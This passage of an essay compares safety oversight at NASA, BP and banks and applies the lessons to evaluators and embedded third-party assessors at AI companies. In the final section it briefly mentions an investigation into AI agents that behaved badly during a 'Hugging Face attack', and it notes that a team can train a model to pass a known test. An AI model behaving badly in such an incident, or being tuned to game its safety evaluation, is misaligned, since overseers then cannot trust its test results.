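Woods also describes the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". A safety unit raises questions that stop work (the cold water), but has nothing to offer when managers ask how to reduce the risk within their budget and deadline (the empty gun). Managers put up with this for a while after an accident, but as memories fade they push the unit aside. Woods would give the unit a substantial budget to fix the problems it finds.

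NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, has done something similar. *Managing Risks* (2012), by the management scholars Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, describes a board of independent experts there that challenges each project's engineers and sets aside reserves of money and time. A part that extends an earlier design might need a reserve of 10 to 20 per cent of its cost, and a wholly new one 50 to 75 per cent. When the experts find a fault, the project already has money and time to fix it. The evaluator with the blood-thinner results would probably get a better reception if she could also offer two engineers and a spare week to fix the problem.

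Boeing's Starliner flight shows the harm that too much distance can do. In June 2024 the capsule took two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and it temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, although Boeing thought it could safely carry the crew. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft the following March.

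An investigation into Starliner's crewed test flight, which NASA released in February 2026, criticised the agency as well as Boeing. Aerospace America quotes its finding that NASA's "limited touch" management had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify Starliner confidently. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged in an agency statement that Boeing had built Starliner but "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space." According to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, he also said that NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

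The harmful distance here was between NASA and its supplier, rather than between safety staff and the rest of NASA, but it limits knowledge in much the same way. An inspector who sees only a finished product and the maker's paperwork has to trust the maker about most of what matters. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), NASA's remedy is to rebuild its own engineering expertise and return from "insight", which mostly meant reviewing the contractor's work, to hands-on "oversight". The Columbia board had criticised the shuttle programme 23 years earlier for moving from oversight to insight.

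### BP after Deepwater Horizon

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on several industrial disasters, makes the best-known case for central safety functions in heavy industry. In *Organising for Safety* (2019) he argues that a company's structure creates its culture. Employees pay more attention to what their boss measures than to the slogans and training that companies often use to improve safety. BP used to run its business units almost as separate companies, each with a leader who had to meet cost and production targets. If a unit's engineers and safety specialists report to that leader, the targets will influence their advice, however sincerely the chief executive talks about safety.

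Hopkins would leave the specialists on site but have them answer to a central function whose head reports to the chief executive. The local manager could still direct some of their daily work, but the centre would control pay and promotion. His evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, so it largely leaves out decentralised companies that have avoided disasters.

By contrast, BP seems to have reduced its safety team's access to senior management in at least one unit before 2010. In ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010), reporters asked why the Alaskan subsidiary had moved its safety oversight team down a tier and cut its direct line to the unit's president, soon after Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive. BP didn't reply, so this is only the reporters' claim.

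In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 people. That September, BP created a Safety and Operational Risk function. SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010) describes how the function's specialists would work inside BP's operating units, such as refineries and exploration projects, while still belonging to the function. They could intervene in any of BP's technical activities, and the function's head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the incoming chief executive. This structure was close to what Hopkins recommends.

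BP's early account of the results suggests that the company was willing to lose money for safety. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that BP shut down a producing field so that people could work on the pipelines, and that it had rejected some drilling rigs that fell short of its standards or was negotiating changes to them. BP chose these examples itself, nine months into a campaign to restore its reputation. But shutting down fields and rejecting rigs is expensive, and a safety function that existed only for show wouldn't have led BP to do either.

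Later figures look better still. BP reported 74 leaks and other releases in the most serious category in 2011, 43 in 2012, 20 in 2013 and 28 in 2014. The overall drop is consistent with Hopkins's theory, but the new function may not have caused it. BP had also sold many of its older assets, including the Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 workers in 2005. It had tied bonuses more closely to safety, and it was dealing with prosecutors and new drilling rules. A fairer test would be whether leaks fell most in the BP units where the embedded specialists intervened most.

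BP's choice of a second safety head raises Woods's dilemma again. *BP names new safety head* (ISHN, January 2013) reported that Bob Fryar, who had run production in BP's exploration and production business, would take over. He would have known where managers cut corners and which fixes were practical, but he might also have found it hard to be tough on former colleagues whose problems he understood.

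### Risk officers in banks

Banking offers better statistics than spaceflight because there are many banks and they report their losses. A bank's chief risk officer monitors the loans and trades that could ruin it, but having one is not enough to protect the bank. Executives at Lehman Brothers increasingly disregarded warnings from their respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and moved her to another job in 2007, the year before the bank collapsed.

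Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli therefore tried to measure how much standing risk managers had. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), they studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They recorded whether each company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and one of the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also looked at the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent directors had banking experience. They combined these measures into one score using principal component analysis, which gave more weight to features that tended to occur together.

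Companies with a high score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, about 12 days a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

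Who the risk officer reports to also seems to matter. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks whose officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008, though mostly this meant smaller losses. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly were unrelated to results or were associated with worse ones.

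But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks are cautious and each lose 2 per cent of their assets in a crisis, while the other 50 are bold and each lose 6 per cent. Suppose also that 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a powerful risk officer, and that these officers have no effect on losses.

| | Cautious banks (lose 2%) | Bold banks (lose 6%) | Average loss |
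|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 10 | 40 | 5.2% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that strong risk officers nearly halve a bank's losses. Comparisons like this can also understate how useful risk officers are, since a bank that plans to take big risks may hire a strong risk officer because it needs one.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each company with itself in other years. If a bank has always been cautious, its caution can't explain why its tail risk fell after its risk managers gained standing. They also relate each year's risk to the previous year's score, so a bad year can't have caused the score it is compared with. These steps help a good deal, but they can't rule out that a new chief executive strengthened the risk function and sold the riskiest loans at the same time. Aebi and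 colleagues adjust for differences between banks, such as size and ownership, which leaves more room for unmeasured caution to explain their results. However, their finding about independent boards counts against the idea that well-governed banks simply do everything better.

The bank studies are still the best statistical evidence that the status of people responsible for managing risk is related to later outcomes. They measure risk officers' status and reporting lines, but not how often those officers blocked a deal. A powerful officer may have helped mainly by discouraging traders from proposing the worst deals.

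### Risk managers beside the traders

Kaplan and Mikes think the right distance between risk experts and the teams they review depends on how fast the risks change. A spacecraft takes years to build and its dangers change slowly, so outside experts can review it at intervals. A bank's position can change with every trade, so a review every few months would always be out of date.

Their example of the second kind is JPMorgan's private bank, which manages money for wealthy clients. From 2007 its risk managers worked within the business and reported both to its executives and to a central risk function. They could ask a portfolio manager every day what would happen if a market fell or two investments dropped together. Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers can "go native", joining the inner circle of the unit's leaders and helping make deals instead of questioning them. They think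 the chief risk officer and ultimately the chief executive have to prevent this.

The year the article came out, another part of JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion. The losses came from London traders in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash. That office had its own risk managers too, and the bank had a central risk function. JPMorgan's internal review, published in January 2013, found that the office's risk team was understaffed and that its risk committee seldom met and had no regular members from outside the office. Some of the risk managers didn't feel independent enough to ask hard questions or to raise concerns effectively with the central function.

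One bank therefore had both the model case of a mixed arrangement and a bad failure of one that looked much like it. Boeing's delegated engineers, some of whom hardly knew their new supervisors, had a similar problem. A company could easily check for it by asking each embedded evaluator when she last disagreed with the product team and what her central manager did about it.

A specialist who sees a problem also needs enough standing within the team to insist on addressing it. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their mixed team, so they had to compromise on practices they thought important.

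### What is different about AI companies

NASA's warrant holders could refuse to waive written requirements, but AI companies have few agreed requirements. For example, no recognised standard sets how often an assistant may give dangerous medical advice. An evaluator with the authority to stop a release would therefore have to rely on her own judgement, which executives would easily overrule.

A company could write its own standard. For example, it could allow dangerous advice in no more than one in 1,000 long medical conversations, and let only the central safety team waive the limit. The evaluator's nine failures in 200 conversations are 45 times that rate, so the product manager would have to ask for a waiver, and the evaluator wouldn't have to prove that someone will be hurt. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limit, the company would need about 3,000 test conversations in a row without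 a failure. Software can run that many overnight and flag the doubtful ones, whereas NASA could never launch the same shuttle 3,000 times. However, people will disagree about which answers count as dangerous, and a team that knows the test can train its model to pass it.

Independent review is more disruptive when products change quickly. A two-week review adds little to the five years it takes to build a spacecraft, but a company that updates its model every month would spend half its time waiting. By Kaplan and Mikes's reasoning, AI companies look more like the private bank than the spacecraft laboratory, which favours evaluators who work with the product team every day but report to someone outside it. Slower reviews still make sense for a new and much more capable model, because its dangers may be unfamiliar and the company can't recall a copy that someone has stolen.

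The most important difference is probably that AI companies are more weakly regulated. A bank's risk officer can warn that supervisors will punish a reckless decision, and BP's specialists began work while prosecutors were investigating the company. An AI evaluator can seldom give that kind of warning about an everyday fault. A bank also has a reason to listen to its risk officer because it loses money on its own bad loans. Much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people outside the company, which gives executives less reason to protect the person who predicts it. The same reporting line may therefore achieve less at an AI company than at a bank.

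At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation, suggested borrowing from nuclear safety. This would bring useful habits to AI safety, such as asking what happens when two safeguards fail together, but it wouldn't create an equivalent of the regulator who can shut a reactor down.

### Outside evaluators on the premises

In 2026 the leading developers began planning another mixed arrangement, in which the evaluator works inside the company but for a different employer. NPR reports that Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access. METR and Redwood Research had revealed in a report how large the Hugging Face attack was and how badly the AI agents had behaved, but they called the investigation "brief", and many safety researchers wanted outsiders to have more access. OpenAI's pilot of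 embedded assessments followed in November.

Assessors like these do well on some of Woods's requirements. No manager at the AI company sets their pay, and working on the premises lets them see much more than an outsider who gets a finished model and a deadline. They are less involved than Woods would like, because they don't decide releases. How well informed they are depends on whether employees will talk to them, and the October dismissals may have made employees less willing. An engineer who has heard Korbak's account of why OpenAI fired him may tell assessors only what is in the official documents. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four organisations in the November pilot.

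Bank supervisors have tried something similar for much longer. Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners working full time inside the largest American banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why it had missed so much. The people he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one reported seeing this capture begin within three weeks of starting the job. These examiners had a public employer and legal authority, so an outside employer is evidently not enough to prevent capture.

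To guard against this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors permanently at power plants, has long limited how many years each may stay at one site. AI assessors could rotate too, although each newcomer would need months to learn how the company trains and tests its models. Shorter stays protect independence but leave assessors knowing less about the company, which is the same conflict Woods described.

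Assessors who hope to be invited back have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had. A multi-year contract, paid from a fund that several companies contribute to, would reduce that pressure. The assessors also need a way to bypass the executives whose decisions they may criticise. At OpenAI, they could send their findings directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee before a launch.
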